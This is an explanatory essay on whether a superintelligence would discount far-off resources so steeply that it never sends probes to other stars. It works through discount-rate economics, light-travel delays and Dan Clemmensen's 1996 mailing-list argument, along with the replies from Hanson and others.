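# Would a superintelligence discount distant resources too steeply to colonise space?

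## What is a discount rate, and why does distance matter to it?

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. If people ever build one, it might settle other star systems, probably by sending self-replicating probes to build industry and computers there. A star gives off vastly more energy than a probe needs for the journey, but the benefits come late. In 1996 Dan Clemmensen argued on a mailing list that a superintelligence might never send a probe, because the same mass would be worth more as a computer at home than anything the probe could send back years later. Whether he was right depends largely on the discount rate, which economists use to compare benefits that arrive at different times.

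The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the present value of a future benefit falls as the benefit moves later. The discount factor is the present value of one unit received after a given delay. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines it as the amount of consumption a society should be willing to give up today to gain one extra unit at a later date. If that amount is 0.6 units, the discount factor for that date is 0.6. At a constant rate r and a delay of T years, the factor is e^(-rT), and the present value of a benefit is its size multiplied by the factor.

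Suppose a machine takes 50 units of resources to build today and yields 100 units in 20 years, and nothing at any other time. At a discount rate of 3%, the discount factor is e^(-0.6), about 0.55, so the 100 units have a present value of 55 and the machine is worth building. At 4%, the factor is 0.45 and the present value is 45, so it is not worth building.

Governments routinely do this calculation. The British finance ministry's manual, *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (HM Treasury, 2026), sets a rate of 3.5% after inflation, compounded once a year, so one unit received in 30 years is worth 0.356 today. The exponential formula gives 0.350, and at low rates this difference hardly matters.

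Because the delay is an exponent in the discounting formula, modest disagreements about the rate lead to very large disagreements about how much far-future benefits are worth today. Greaves traces the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, over how much climate action is worth its cost, almost entirely to their discount rates of 1.4% and 5%. At those rates, the present values of a benefit a century away differ by a factor of about 37.

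### Three reasons to discount

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons. *The Social Discount Rate* (Broughel, 2017) lists time preference, the diminishing value of extra consumption, the opportunity cost of capital and aversion to risk. For an interstellar probe, it helps to separate pure time preference, opportunity cost and the risk that the benefit never arrives, because any one of them can apply to an agent without the others.

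Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. HM Treasury describes it as society's "impatience" and puts it at 0.5% a year. Many philosophers and economists think it should be zero. Greaves reports that their basic argument appeals to impartiality: curing a person's headache is equally valuable in any year. In *Energy policy and the further future*, Parfit (1983) compared discounting for time alone to a "spatial discount rate", under which a harm would matter less the further away it happened. A spatial discount rate looks plainly arbitrary, and Parfit thought discounting for time alone was no less arbitrary.

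However, Greaves cites a calculation by Kenneth Arrow in which, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations who will be richer than they are. Some economists accept a positive rate for this reason. Others keep the zero rate and conclude that Arrow's assumptions overstate how much the rich gain from extra income.

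This debate is about what a society ought to value, so it doesn't predict what a machine will value. A superintelligence could have a pure time preference of zero or of 50% a year, depending on how its goals turned out. A constant rate would keep its plans stable, whereas an agent that discounts the near future more steeply than the far future may plan a launch for the next century and then cancel it as the date approaches, even though it has learned nothing new.

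Opportunity cost, by contrast, is what a resource would have produced in its best other use. Suppose a perfectly patient agent has 100 units of capital that would grow at 5% a year, compounded continuously. After 20 years it would have 272 units. A project that ties up the same capital and pays back 200 units in year 20 is a bad deal, even though the agent cares about year 20 as much as it cares about today. Both payoffs fall on the same date, so the agent's patience doesn't affect the comparison. Greaves presents this as an arbitrage argument. If capital elsewhere earns r, nobody should pay more than e^(-rT) now for one unit at time T, because investing the same funds would yield more than one unit by then. Clemmensen makes this kind of argument about mass instead of capital. It holds only as long as the alternative investment keeps growing.

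Risk also raises the discount rate. If there is the same small chance h each year that something destroys the benefit before it arrives, the chance that it survives T years is e^(-hT). This has the same form as a discount factor, so a hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the discount rate. HM Treasury's 3.5% includes an allowance of this size for catastrophic risk.

Some risks do not grow with the delay. If a probe has a 30% chance of failing to copy itself on arrival, the expected benefit drops by 30% once, whether the trip took ten years or a thousand. That risk should be included in the estimate of the benefit, because putting it into the yearly rate would exaggerate it for distant stars and understate it for near ones. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, similarly recommend that the discount rate reflect only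 timing and "systematic" risk, meaning the extent to which a benefit rises and falls with society's general prosperity.

Freeman and Groom adjust the discount rate for systematic risk. Most projects bring their largest benefits when times are good. A few, like preparations for a pandemic, bring them in a disaster, when people need help most, and for these they recommend a rate of 1.5% instead of the 3% for an ordinary project. By the same logic, an agent that cares about surviving should discount a colony less steeply if the colony would outlast a catastrophe at home.

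### The Ramsey rule

The usual way to put a number on the rate is a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, and a project has to earn more than r to justify giving up consumption today. Delta (δ) is pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Eta (η) is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when the recipient's consumption rises by 1%. Freeman and Groom recommend an η of 1.25 for Britain, which makes an extra pound worth 2.4 times as much to a person with half the income.

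So the product ηg is a discount for future wealth. If people in 2100 will be much richer than people today, one more unit will do less for them, and there is less reason to give it up now for their sake. HM Treasury's guidance set δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for catastrophe to get 3.5%. The University of York (2026) reported that the British government lowered the headline rate to 3% in November 2026 after Freeman and Groom's review.

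r can be large even when δ is zero. The French government's 2005 Lebègue report rejected pure time preference. Greaves lists its other inputs as 2% growth and an η of 2, which gave a discount rate of 4%, higher than the British one. Faster growth makes r extremely high, as in the table, where δ is zero throughout.

| Growth of consumption (g) | r if η = 1 | Value now of one unit in 10 years | r if η = 2 | Value now of one unit in 10 years |
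|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.82 | 4% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.37 | 20% | 0.14 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.0025 |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 69% | 0.001 | 139% | 0.000001 |

In the last row, the economy doubles every year, which is far outside human experience. After a decade it is 1,024 times richer. An extra unit is then worth 1/1,024 of what it is worth today if η is 1, and about a millionth if η is 2. Even a perfectly patient agent in this economy would therefore discount future resources so steeply that it would look very impatient to an observer.

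How far this applies to a superintelligence depends on its η, and there is no obvious reason for that to resemble a person's. An agent that valued its trillionth computer as highly as its first would have an η of zero, so the term ηg would vanish. HM Treasury's guidance similarly discounted health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, on the ground that an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise.

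Even with both δ and η at zero, opportunity cost would remain. Greaves separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a project is better than consuming the resources now, which the Ramsey rule is used to decide. The second is whether the project is better than some alternative investment, which depends on the return on that alternative. If a society saves exactly as much as it should, the Ramsey discount rate equals that return. If it saves too little, a project can pass the Ramsey test and still be worse than another investment. For a superintelligence deciding whether to launch a probe or turn the same material into computers, the second question will usually be the one that matters, at least while it is still building.

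### Distance as delay

None of these reasons is about distance. A kilogram of matter in another star system is as useful to someone there as a kilogram here is to someone here. Distance lowers the distant kilogram's value to an agent at home only because it takes time to cross and, where the hazard builds up year by year, because more can go wrong in that time.

For a star d light years away, and a probe that travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, the delay before anything useful comes back has three parts:

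T = d/v + b + d

The probe travels for d/v years and then spends b years building. Its first message home, moving at the speed of light, takes another d years. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away. At a tenth of light speed, the trip takes 42 years and the message 4.2, so if building takes ten years, the total delay is 56.2 years. A probe can't outrun light, so even with better engines and instant construction, the delay for the nearest star can never be less than 8.4 years.

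| Discount rate | 8.4 years (the limit) | 46.2 years (a tenth of light speed) | 56.2 years (with ten years of building) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 69% | 0.003 | about 10^(-14) | about 10^(-17) |

At a discount rate of 3%, roughly what the British government uses to assess a railway, a benefit from the nearest star keeps a quarter of its value if building takes no time. A probe would have to return four units for each unit put into it, which seems easy with a whole star's resources available. At 69% it would have to return about 80 trillion, which is much harder but not obviously impossible.

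The value of reaching more distant stars is much more sensitive to the discount rate. If a star is 1,000 light years away, the delay at the same speed is 11,000 years, and a rate of only 1% divides the benefit by around 10^48. It would be unwise to take this figure too literally. Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury stop using a standard rate beyond 125 years and analyse the effects on welfare directly, because any error in the rate compounds over time.

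Uncertainty about the discount rate also lowers the effective rate for distant benefits, an effect the economist Martin Weitzman made well known. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. For a benefit 100 years off, the two discount factors are 0.37 and 0.007. Their average is 0.19, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%, well under the 3% average of the two rates. The longer the delay, the closer the effective rate comes to the lowest rate still thought possible. This is why HM Treasury's guidance lowered its rate for more distant years, from 3.5% to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. An agent would therefore need to be nearly certain that its discount rate will stay high before it could reject a journey of many centuries because of discounting.

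The last term in the formula, the d years for the message, applies only if the benefit has to be sent home. For an agent that just wants the distant computers to exist, the delay ends when they start running. The other two terms apply to every agent. For the nearest star, they add up to more than four years even with the fastest possible probe, and more than four decades at a tenth of light speed. Would any of the three reasons for discounting (impatience, a better use for the mass, or the danger that nothing ever arrives) be strong enough to keep a superintelligence at home?

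## What is the argument that a superintelligence would stay at home?

Clemmensen's argument began as a reply to an objection. In September 1996, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human biological limits through technology, were arguing about what a superintelligence would do with the solar system. One of them expected it to use up the asteroids and comets first. In *Darwinian Extropy*, Tim Robbins (1996) thought a superintelligence that consumed so much was unlikely to stop at one solar system. If so, he reasoned, another superintelligence should already have consumed every star, unless humanity was the first species to think of building one.

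Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, described a superintelligence that wanted as much computing power as possible and would stay at home after using everything in its own star system. It could immediately turn any mass it might send to another star into more computers at home. Because it would think so fast, anything a probe returned would arrive "an incredibly large number of computational cycles into the future".

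He developed the idea over the next two and a half weeks, mostly in reply to Robin Hanson, then a social scientist at Caltech. Put together from those posts, and in its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. One superintelligence controls the whole star system.
2. It wants as much computing speed and capacity as it can get.
3. Any mass that could go into a probe could go into a computer at home instead, and start work at once.
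4. A probe can contribute only mass or information that comes back.
5. The superintelligence can work out the information at home before the probe could return it.
6. Returned mass would come too late to make up for the computing lost in the meantime.

So the superintelligence keeps the mass and sends no probe. Clemmensen argued directly for the claim about information. He said little about returned mass except that the payback time is very long, although the conclusion depends on that step.

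### One controller with one goal

Clemmensen had written a week earlier that most goals are easier to reach with more intelligence, so an agent with almost any goal would try to become more intelligent and would want computing power to do so. That makes the desire for computers very common, but a weaker reason to stay at home. An agent that wants computers only as a means will eventually use them to pursue its final goal, which might require other stars. The argument for staying at home works best for an agent whose final goal is itself a kind of computing, such as proving theorems.

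Clemmensen also said that the superintelligence would maximise computing only until some breakthrough gave it a different goal. Hanson (1996), replying the next morning, treated this as a separate scenario. He doubted that it would prevent colonisation, because some parts of the system would surely go on wanting computers and others would value exploration for its own sake. But the possibility of a new goal also makes delayed benefits less valuable, since the superintelligence may no longer want them when they arrive. If the hazard of such a breakthrough is 10% a year, a benefit delayed by 56.2 years, as in the earlier example of the nearest star, has a 0.4% chance of arriving while the superintelligence still wants it. Clemmensen didn't pursue this, though it would be a reason to stay at home even for a patient agent whose computers had stopped growing.

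Clemmensen's main answer to Hanson was that there is only one controller. Hanson had been writing about what he called the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to give rise to life that spreads visibly through space. In August 1996, he told the list in *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1996) that a single member of an advanced society could probably start an expansion even if all the others stayed at home. Clemmensen objected on 9 September that Hanson was assuming more than one superintelligence per system. If there were only one, nobody else could start an expansion when it chose to stay at home. Hanson's later paper of the same name (Hanson, 1998) limits his claim to societies with enough internal competition for members to act on different views.

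Clemmensen expected only one superintelligence because he imagined the first as an experimenter with a workstation and some software, able to improve itself very quickly. He cited 30 years in which computing capability had doubled every 18 months. Engineers were already using computers to develop the next generation, he wrote, but no intelligence that included a computer yet existed to redesign itself. Hanson agreed that the doubling would probably continue. He expected growth to speed up but not to run away suddenly, because the main expense in research is trying ideas out, and cleverness helps only a little with that. By 1998 Clemmensen was less certain. He still thought that the first superintelligence would take over before a second appeared, but he called a single entity only one of a wide range of possibilities.

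Even a lone superintelligence might not stay unified. Anders Sandberg (1996) argued that signal delays would make a spread-out mind very slow unless its parts had a good deal of autonomy. He expected a slow "metamind" to set overall goals for many quicker minds, and he saw no reason why some of those wouldn't leave to become the minds of other systems. A signal takes more than eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune. In that time, a part that thinks a million times faster than a person would do as much thinking as a person does in about 950 years.

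### The neutron star

Clemmensen proposed that a superintelligence could shorten the delays by turning itself into a neutron star, the collapsed core of a massive star. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gives such objects a size of about ten kilometres. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the longest delay across a sphere of radius R as 2R/c, where c is the speed of light.

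| Size of the computer | Radius | Longest signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune's orbit | 4.5 billion km | 8.3 hours |
| Earth's orbit | 150 million km | 17 minutes |
| The Sun | 696,000 km | 4.6 seconds |
| The Earth | 6,400 km | 0.04 seconds |
| A neutron star | 10 km | 0.00007 seconds |

Clemmensen had made the suggestion before, in an essay of April 1996 that Damien Broderick (2002) reposted as *Paths to the Singularity*. He estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun would run six to nine orders of magnitude faster as a neutron star than as ordinary atoms. Part of the gain would come from shorter distances and part from faster components. Sandberg's figures make this range more plausible. Molecular parts break down if they switch more than about 10^15 times a second, whereas nuclear reactions have a timescale of around 4 × 10^(-24) seconds, some 250 million times shorter than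 the fastest molecular switching time.

It is unclear whether anyone could build a computer from such matter. Sandberg thought the bulk of a neutron star, which is probably a superfluid, was unsuitable for storing information, and he called the existence of stable structures in still denser matter uncertain. Clemmensen (1997) admitted that he had done no rigorous analysis and had taken the idea from *Dragon's Egg*, Robert Forward's novel about life on a neutron star. A year later he proposed that only the crust would compute, with a thousand times the density of ordinary matter and, because of shorter signal delays, at least a thousand times the speed. Shorter delays can't account for all of that speedup, because packing matter a thousand times more densely brings neighbouring parts only ten times closer together.

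The crust design also creates a problem for the larger argument. Most of the solar system's mass would sit in the core, which Clemmensen described as hard to use for computation. The superintelligence could therefore make a probe from a kilogram of the mass bound for the core and lose almost no computing power. The probe would need to leave before the collapse, though, since the escape speed from a neutron star is about half the speed of light.

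Compressing a computer would let its parts communicate sooner, but a computer already at the physical limit would do no more operations per second. According to Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, a limit that depends on its mass and not its volume. Compression would not answer Sandberg's objection either. If the parts of a neutron-star computer took one step every 10^(-15) seconds, each could take 67 billion steps while a signal crossed the star.

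### What could a probe contribute?

On 22 September, after Hanson asked why computer hardware should determine a discount rate, Clemmensen restated his case. He wrote that a probe could bring home either mass or information from outside the system. A superintelligence, he argued, could instead use the probe's mass for computing and produce the information locally, long before any report arrived.

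Hanson replied that a computer can't compute everything if it lacks the right inputs. No amount of thinking about general laws will reveal which minerals lie under a particular planet's surface. He then asked whether Clemmensen could prove that a computer has a "universal minimum discount rate". A day later, Hanson summed up the claim as he understood it. If the probe's mass stayed at home, it could compute any information from the rest of the universe faster than a colony could return it. He called this remarkable. As a claim about all information, it is almost certainly false.

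The argument would still work if the superintelligence couldn't compute the facts that the probe would report, as long as it preferred whatever the probe's mass could compute during the wait. An agent that wanted proofs of theorems might have little use for a survey of distant rocks, and it could learn a good deal about them with telescopes at home. In a reply that Clemmensen quoted on 25 September, Nick Bostrom also saw no obvious reason for superintelligences to care about the detailed structure of faraway regions.

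That leaves mass, which is harder to dismiss because any agent that wants computers has a use for it. Sending a probe to get it seems to take few resources. Eugene Leitl (1996), another member of the list, objected that a self-replicating probe is so small that losing it would make no noticeable difference to the system. A recent estimate suggests that the energy is small too. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours.

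However, a 10-kilogram computer is as small a gain as a 10-kilogram probe is a loss, so the small loss alone does not settle the matter. The choice depends on what each becomes by the time the probe produces a return. The probe can copy itself and use the material of another star system, so its return need not be proportional to its own mass. For the argument to succeed, the kilograms kept at home would have to multiply on a similar scale.

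Clemmensen's list is also complete only for an agent that cares just about what its home system can compute. If the agent wanted as much computing as possible anywhere, a colony would serve that goal even if it sent nothing back.

### Speed of thought and opportunity cost

On 22 September, Clemmensen combined two reasons why a late return would be worth little to a superintelligence. He wrote that it thinks so fast that the return is too far off, and that the computing power it gives up by sending the probe would be worth more. An agent could accept one reason without the other.

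The argument from speed concerns subjective time, which is measured by how much thinking an agent does. For an agent that thinks a million times faster than a person, a wait of 56 years is 56 million subjective years. But the longer subjective wait reduces the value of the return only if the agent discounts by subjective time. At even 1% per subjective year, a benefit would lose half its value for every 36 calendar minutes of delay. An agent with no pure time preference would value the return just as highly at any speed of thought. So the argument depends on a premise missing from the numbered list, that the agent is impatient and its impatience keeps pace with its thinking. Hanson replied the same day that he saw no reason to expect this.

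Opportunity cost could give even a patient superintelligence a reason to stay at home. Mass or energy kept there increases the agent's computing capacity at some yearly rate, the return to local computation. If mass at home multiplies faster than a probe can multiply it elsewhere, sending the probe leaves the agent with less computing power when the payoff arrives. The same reasoning applies to the patient investor whose capital grows at 5%. The argument holds only if the home return stays high for the whole wait.

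With Clemmensen's 18-month doubling, capacity would multiply about 190 billion times over 56.2 years. A probe would have great difficulty competing if each kilogram kept at home caused growth like that. But much of the improvement in computers has come from better designs, and a superintelligence with one kilogram less would still discover nearly all of them. It could also transmit the designs to a colony at the speed of light. Sending the probe would therefore give up only the growth that the extra kilogram itself would have caused at home.

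When Hanson pressed him, Clemmensen argued from opportunity cost. He wrote that he was no economist, but thought the discount rate would be very high because the probe's mass was so useful for computing. This is the better of his two arguments, since it doesn't require a superintelligence to have any particular attitude to time. Bostrom also distinguished between the two arguments in his reply, and doubted that the small investment could outweigh gains lasting perhaps billions of years.

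### The jump in the discount rate

The return at home can't stay high for ever if it depends on converting fresh material into computers, because the material runs out. Clemmensen wrote on 9 September that the discount rate has "a very large discontinuity" when the superintelligence has put all local resources to use.

He didn't say whether the rate would jump up or down. If it reflects opportunity cost, it should go down. While there are still asteroids to convert, machinery can make more machinery, so its output compounds. Once there is nothing left to convert, a computer does the same amount of computing each year and no longer multiplies. A patient agent would then have more reason to look outside the system. Hanson had already said that morning that colonisation would start to look attractive when growth at home stopped, because competition would favour those who cared about longer timescales.

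However, the computing power given up to build a probe would jump once all the mass was in use, and Clemmensen may have had this in mind. While there are still unused asteroids, the superintelligence can build a probe from one of them without switching anything off. After that, the material has to come from a working computer. The superintelligence makes this sacrifice only once, at launch. The sacrifice does not compound over the decades of the trip as a high discount rate does, so a large enough return can still make up for it.

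Clemmensen expected the superintelligence to stop at this point and use its whole capacity to analyse its next move. He suggested that the only logical conclusion might be that resources outside the system are uneconomical. Hanson replied that whether something is economical depends on the preferences of whoever decides, so Clemmensen needed some process that would lead all superintelligences to put almost no weight on distant returns. More intelligence might help two agents agree about what resources a journey would take, but it wouldn't by itself make them want the same things. Clemmensen answered that a superintelligence would probably control its own internal architecture, and so needn't resemble a person with conflicting wishes. That control might make one mind consistent, but it doesn't explain why separate minds around different stars would all choose the same preferences.

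### What Clemmensen claimed

On 9 September Clemmensen called the scenario plausible, but said that it wasn't the only plausible one and that he didn't necessarily like it. The next day he repeated that he was defending its plausibility, not its truth. Hanson thought even "plausible" was too strong. He considered the scenario merely possible, because without a known process that pushes agents towards the same motives, one should expect diversity across the universe.

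On 25 September, Clemmensen went further and wrote that he did "not really believe" superintelligences would act as he had described, because people cannot understand their motives. He had meant the "computational discount rate" only as an example of how something about being a superintelligence might lead every one of them to decide against exploring. His April essay had treated motives similarly, offering the neutron star only as an example of what a superintelligence might choose.

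The broader possibility is harder to refute, but there is also less to be said for it. If nobody can understand a superintelligence's motives, nobody can rule out a shared reason to stay at home, and nobody has much reason to expect one either. The original example at least rests on premises that people can examine, and several of them were in dispute by the end of the month:

- **One controller:** Sandberg expected signal delays to produce independent minds within a system, and Hanson expected its parts to want different things.
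- **The cost of a probe:** Leitl considered the lost mass negligible.
- **Nothing matters unless it comes back:** Hanson thought that some agents would value exploration and colonies for their own sake.
- **Information is quicker to compute at home:** Hanson disputed this because some answers require outside data. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might not want those answers.
- **Returned mass comes too late:** Bostrom doubted that a small investment could outweigh such large and lasting gains, and Hanson expected patience to win out once local growth ended.
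- **Faster thought means steeper discounting:** Hanson saw no reason why hardware should set the rate.

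## Does thinking faster make an agent less patient?

Clemmensen's argument from speed needs an impatience that keeps pace with thought. Suppose an agent discounts at a rate ρ per subjective year and thinks s times as fast as a person. It lives through s subjective years in each calendar year, so its discount rate by the calendar is

r = s × ρ

At a discount rate of 1% per subjective year and a million-fold speed, r is 10,000 per calendar year, or 1,000,000%. Value halves in (ln 2)/r years, which is the 36 minutes mentioned earlier. In the table, the subjective rate is always 1% and only the speed changes.

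| Speed of thought | Calendar rate (r) | Time to lose half the value | Value left after a day | Value left after 8.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.01 | 69 years | almost all | 0.92 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 25 days | 0.97 | 3 × 10^(-37) |
| 1 million times | 10,000 | 36 minutes | 10^(-12) | 10^(-36,481) |
| 1 billion times | 10 million | 2 seconds | 10^(-11,890) | 10^(-36 million) |

The last column uses the shortest possible delay for a reply from the nearest star. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so nothing a probe could send back would make up for a discount factor of 10^(-36,481). An agent that discounted this steeply would not send a probe, whatever else it could do with the probe's mass.

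An agent this impatient would also do almost nothing at home. At a million-fold speed, a factory that took one day to build would have to return about 780 billion times its cost to be worth building. A message that took 8.3 hours to cross Neptune's orbit would arrive with 0.008% of its value. Clemmensen's superintelligence is supposed to turn every asteroid and planet into computers and perhaps collapse itself into a neutron star, but all of that takes calendar time, so such an agent would never start.

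A lower subjective rate avoids the problem. With a rate of one millionth per subjective year, the same agent would discount at 100% per calendar year. It might then accept construction projects that take months but refuse journeys that take decades. However, the agent's speed gives no reason to expect that particular rate.

### Why would the rate follow the agent's clock?

Hanson objected to Clemmensen that he saw no reason for hardware to set a discount rate. Hardware determines how many steps an agent takes per second, but not how much it wants the results.

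Speeding up a reinforcement learning system, however, can make it less patient. These systems learn by trial and error to collect rewards, and programmers usually give them a discount factor for each step. With a factor of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away have little influence, so a robot that acts ten times a second looks about ten seconds ahead. If its owner speeds it up to 50 actions a second without changing the factor, it looks only two seconds ahead. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe such an agent as "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps get shorter. They remove the effect by rescaling the factor to the length of the step. In this example, that means raising it to about 0.998.

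So a superintelligence could have the impatience that Clemmensen described if its designers fixed a discount factor per step and its hardware later became a million times faster. The impatience would be an accident of that design, so we have no reason to expect it in every superintelligence. Designers who want a machine to plan over months also have an obvious reason to correct it.

Subjective time is also hard to define for a large computer. If a superintelligence doubles its number of processors without making any of them faster, it does twice as much thinking in a day. It would be strange if that alone made it twice as impatient. Perhaps only the speed of a single train of thought should count. In that case, Sandberg's slow "metamind", which he expected to set the overall goals, would be far more patient than the quick minds beneath it.

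Existing AI systems offer a little evidence, though not about superintelligence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models had discount rates three to eight times lower than human controls on a standard questionnaire, which asks people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. On the questionnaire's usual scale, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for the human controls and after more than 200 days for the models. Writing out reasoning before answering made a smaller model less patient and a larger one more patient, so additional thinking had no consistent effect.

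These rates deserve little weight. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave their main model a deadline of one to five years and offered it a small payoff in six months or a large one in ten years. About half the time it chose the ten-year payoff, which would miss the deadline, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. A model whose choices depend this much on order may not have a stable attitude to time.

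Better thinking might even make an agent more patient. The economists Gabaix and Laibson link patience to accurate forecasting. In their framework, people who cannot think carefully about a trade-off, for instance because they are distracted, discount the later reward more. A superintelligence would presumably forecast better than a distracted person.

Thinking faster might also make an agent less patient if it made long waits feel longer, and therefore worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts that a fast mind would find the world slow, since the mind's normal pace would seem neither fast nor slow to it. He also argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that a pain is worse merely because it feels longer. Even if waiting were unpleasant, the unpleasantness would be subtracted from the benefit once, whereas a discount rate shrinks the benefit in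 proportion to its size. A superintelligence would also have plenty of other work to do while it waited.

### Switching off for the journey

If the discount rate followed subjective time, an agent could change it by changing its own speed. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that an advanced civilisation could probably regulate its "mental speed" by running its software more slowly or by hibernating. The value of a late benefit would then depend on how much time the civilisation experienced while it waited.

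In the earlier example, a probe's first return arrives after 56.2 years. If an agent that thinks a million times faster than a human slows to human speed for that period, the return keeps 57% of its value at a discount rate of 1% per subjective year. If the agent stops completely, the return keeps all its value, because no subjective time passes. The agent does no thinking while it is off, but by its own standard it loses nothing by having the same thoughts 56 years later.

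This works only if the agent can store its resources and survive. Uncollected sunlight is lost, and the risk of destruction accumulates with calendar time, even while the agent sleeps. At a 1% chance of destruction each year, an agent that slept for 56.2 years would have a 43% chance of never waking up. Sandberg and colleagues therefore limit their suggestion to cases where the risk is low and the agent gives up little by waiting. Within those limits, discounting by subjective time favours sending the probe and going to sleep.

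### An agent that counts computations

Calendar time is not an obviously better basis for impatience. A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium describes rabbits that travel out of the solar system in suspended animation, on a spacecraft that will never return. With a pure time preference of 3% per calendar year, the mission is worth almost four times as much if the rabbits wake after five years as if they wake after 50. Yet the rabbits experience nothing while they wait, and their lives afterwards are equally happy in both cases.

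A machine could be just as indifferent to dates. Suppose its goal is to maximise the total number of computations it ever performs, at home or elsewhere. It can keep a kilogram of computer at home for a million years, which gives a million kilogram-years of computing. Or it can use the kilogram for a probe that builds a 1,000-kilogram computer at another star within 52 years, which gives just under a billion over the same period. (This assumes for now that the kilogram at home doesn't multiply.) If all the computers run a million times faster, both totals rise a million-fold, and the probe is still about 1,000 times better, because each computation counts the same whenever it happens.

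Sandberg and colleagues argue that such an agent might even prefer to compute later. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that rises with the temperature of the surroundings, and the universe is cooling. They calculate that an agent that saved its energy for the far future, more than a trillion years from now, could do about 10^30 times as much computing with it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting now brings no such gain, because a computer can dump its waste entropy (disorder) into nearby matter that is still out of equilibrium, and can do so equally well at any time. In their analysis, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Both sides assume that a patient agent would want resources far beyond its own star,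 and neither calculation depends on how fast the agent thinks.

### Cannell's economic case

Jacob Cannell argued similarly to Clemmensen in *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, an article from around 2011 on the discussion site LessWrong. He imagined a mind with the structure of a human brain, running on electronic hardware a million times faster than the brain. It would live through a subjective year about every 30 seconds. Light would travel 300 metres in a subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner, and a message to a distant website would take a subjective day or two. Cannell argued that each increase in speed raises the opportunity cost of expansion in proportion, so civilisations would grow inwards rather than outwards.

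Several readers took this as a claim about impatience and objected. One thought that living a million times longer would balance thinking a million times faster. Another wrote that an AI could "simply wait as long as it takes". A third rejected the assumption that a machine that does a century's thinking in a day must care as little about tomorrow as people do about the next century. They expected its natural discount rate to depend more on how long it expected to last and how far ahead it could forecast better than by guessing.

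Cannell replied that he hadn't meant to tie subjective time to the discount rate, and that he tended to agree about expected lifetime. He argued on economic grounds that better computers would let a civilisation double its numbers or intelligence far sooner and more cheaply than space travel would. He also pointed out that thinking faster makes investments in computers seem slower to pay off, just as it does for investments in space.

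Faster thought raises the opportunity cost of waiting only if it also makes computing capacity double in less calendar time. Suppose capacity at home doubles every 18 months. It then doubles about 37 times during a wait of 56.2 years. For an agent that thinks a million times faster, each doubling takes 1.5 million subjective years and the wait takes 56.2 million, so there are still about 37 doublings. Cannell's statement that the opportunity cost rises in proportion to speed therefore needs the further assumption that faster thought shortens the doubling time. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulated human brains, argues that faster minds alone "should not much increase growth". He expects that economy to double every few weeks, mainly because its factories could copy labour as quickly as they copy machines.

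Economists had already asked whose clock to use. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking paper first written in 1978, Krugman (2010) asked how to charge interest on goods that travel close to the speed of light. Less time passes on the ship than on the planets. At 80% of light speed, a return trip to a star 4.2 light years away takes 10.5 years by the planets' clocks and 6.3 by the ship's. If a merchant spends 100 units on the voyage at 5% annual interest, the cargo must bring in 167 units by the planets' clocks but only 136 by the ship's.

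Krugman showed that 167 is right. The merchant could have bought a bond at home instead, and it would have earned interest for 10.5 years, however little time passed on the ship. The same reasoning applies to a mind sped up a million-fold. The bond would still be worth 167, even though the mind would live through 10.5 million subjective years during the voyage. Krugman's result therefore rules out charging a fast thinker for millions of extra years of interest on the same investment. It doesn't determine how high the interest rate should be, and a market full of very impatient lenders would have a very high one.

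### Lifetime and foresight

The commenter's suggestion about lifetime offers a better argument that speed matters. The risk from some hazards, such as a nearby supernova, depends on calendar time, but other risks may build up as a mind thinks. If a mind wears out after a certain amount of thinking, running it faster will wear it out in fewer calendar years.

Hanson expects this of brain emulations, which he thinks would become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. He said on The Jim Rutt Show podcast that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed and live through a subjective century in a month. A reply from the nearest star would then arrive about a hundred subjective centuries after launch. He writes in his book that slow physical transport would be "hugely discouraging" to space travel. This is closer to Clemmensen's view than Hanson's 1996 reply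 was, but it concerns copies of human minds, and a superintelligence might not share their human attitudes to long trips or their limited careers.

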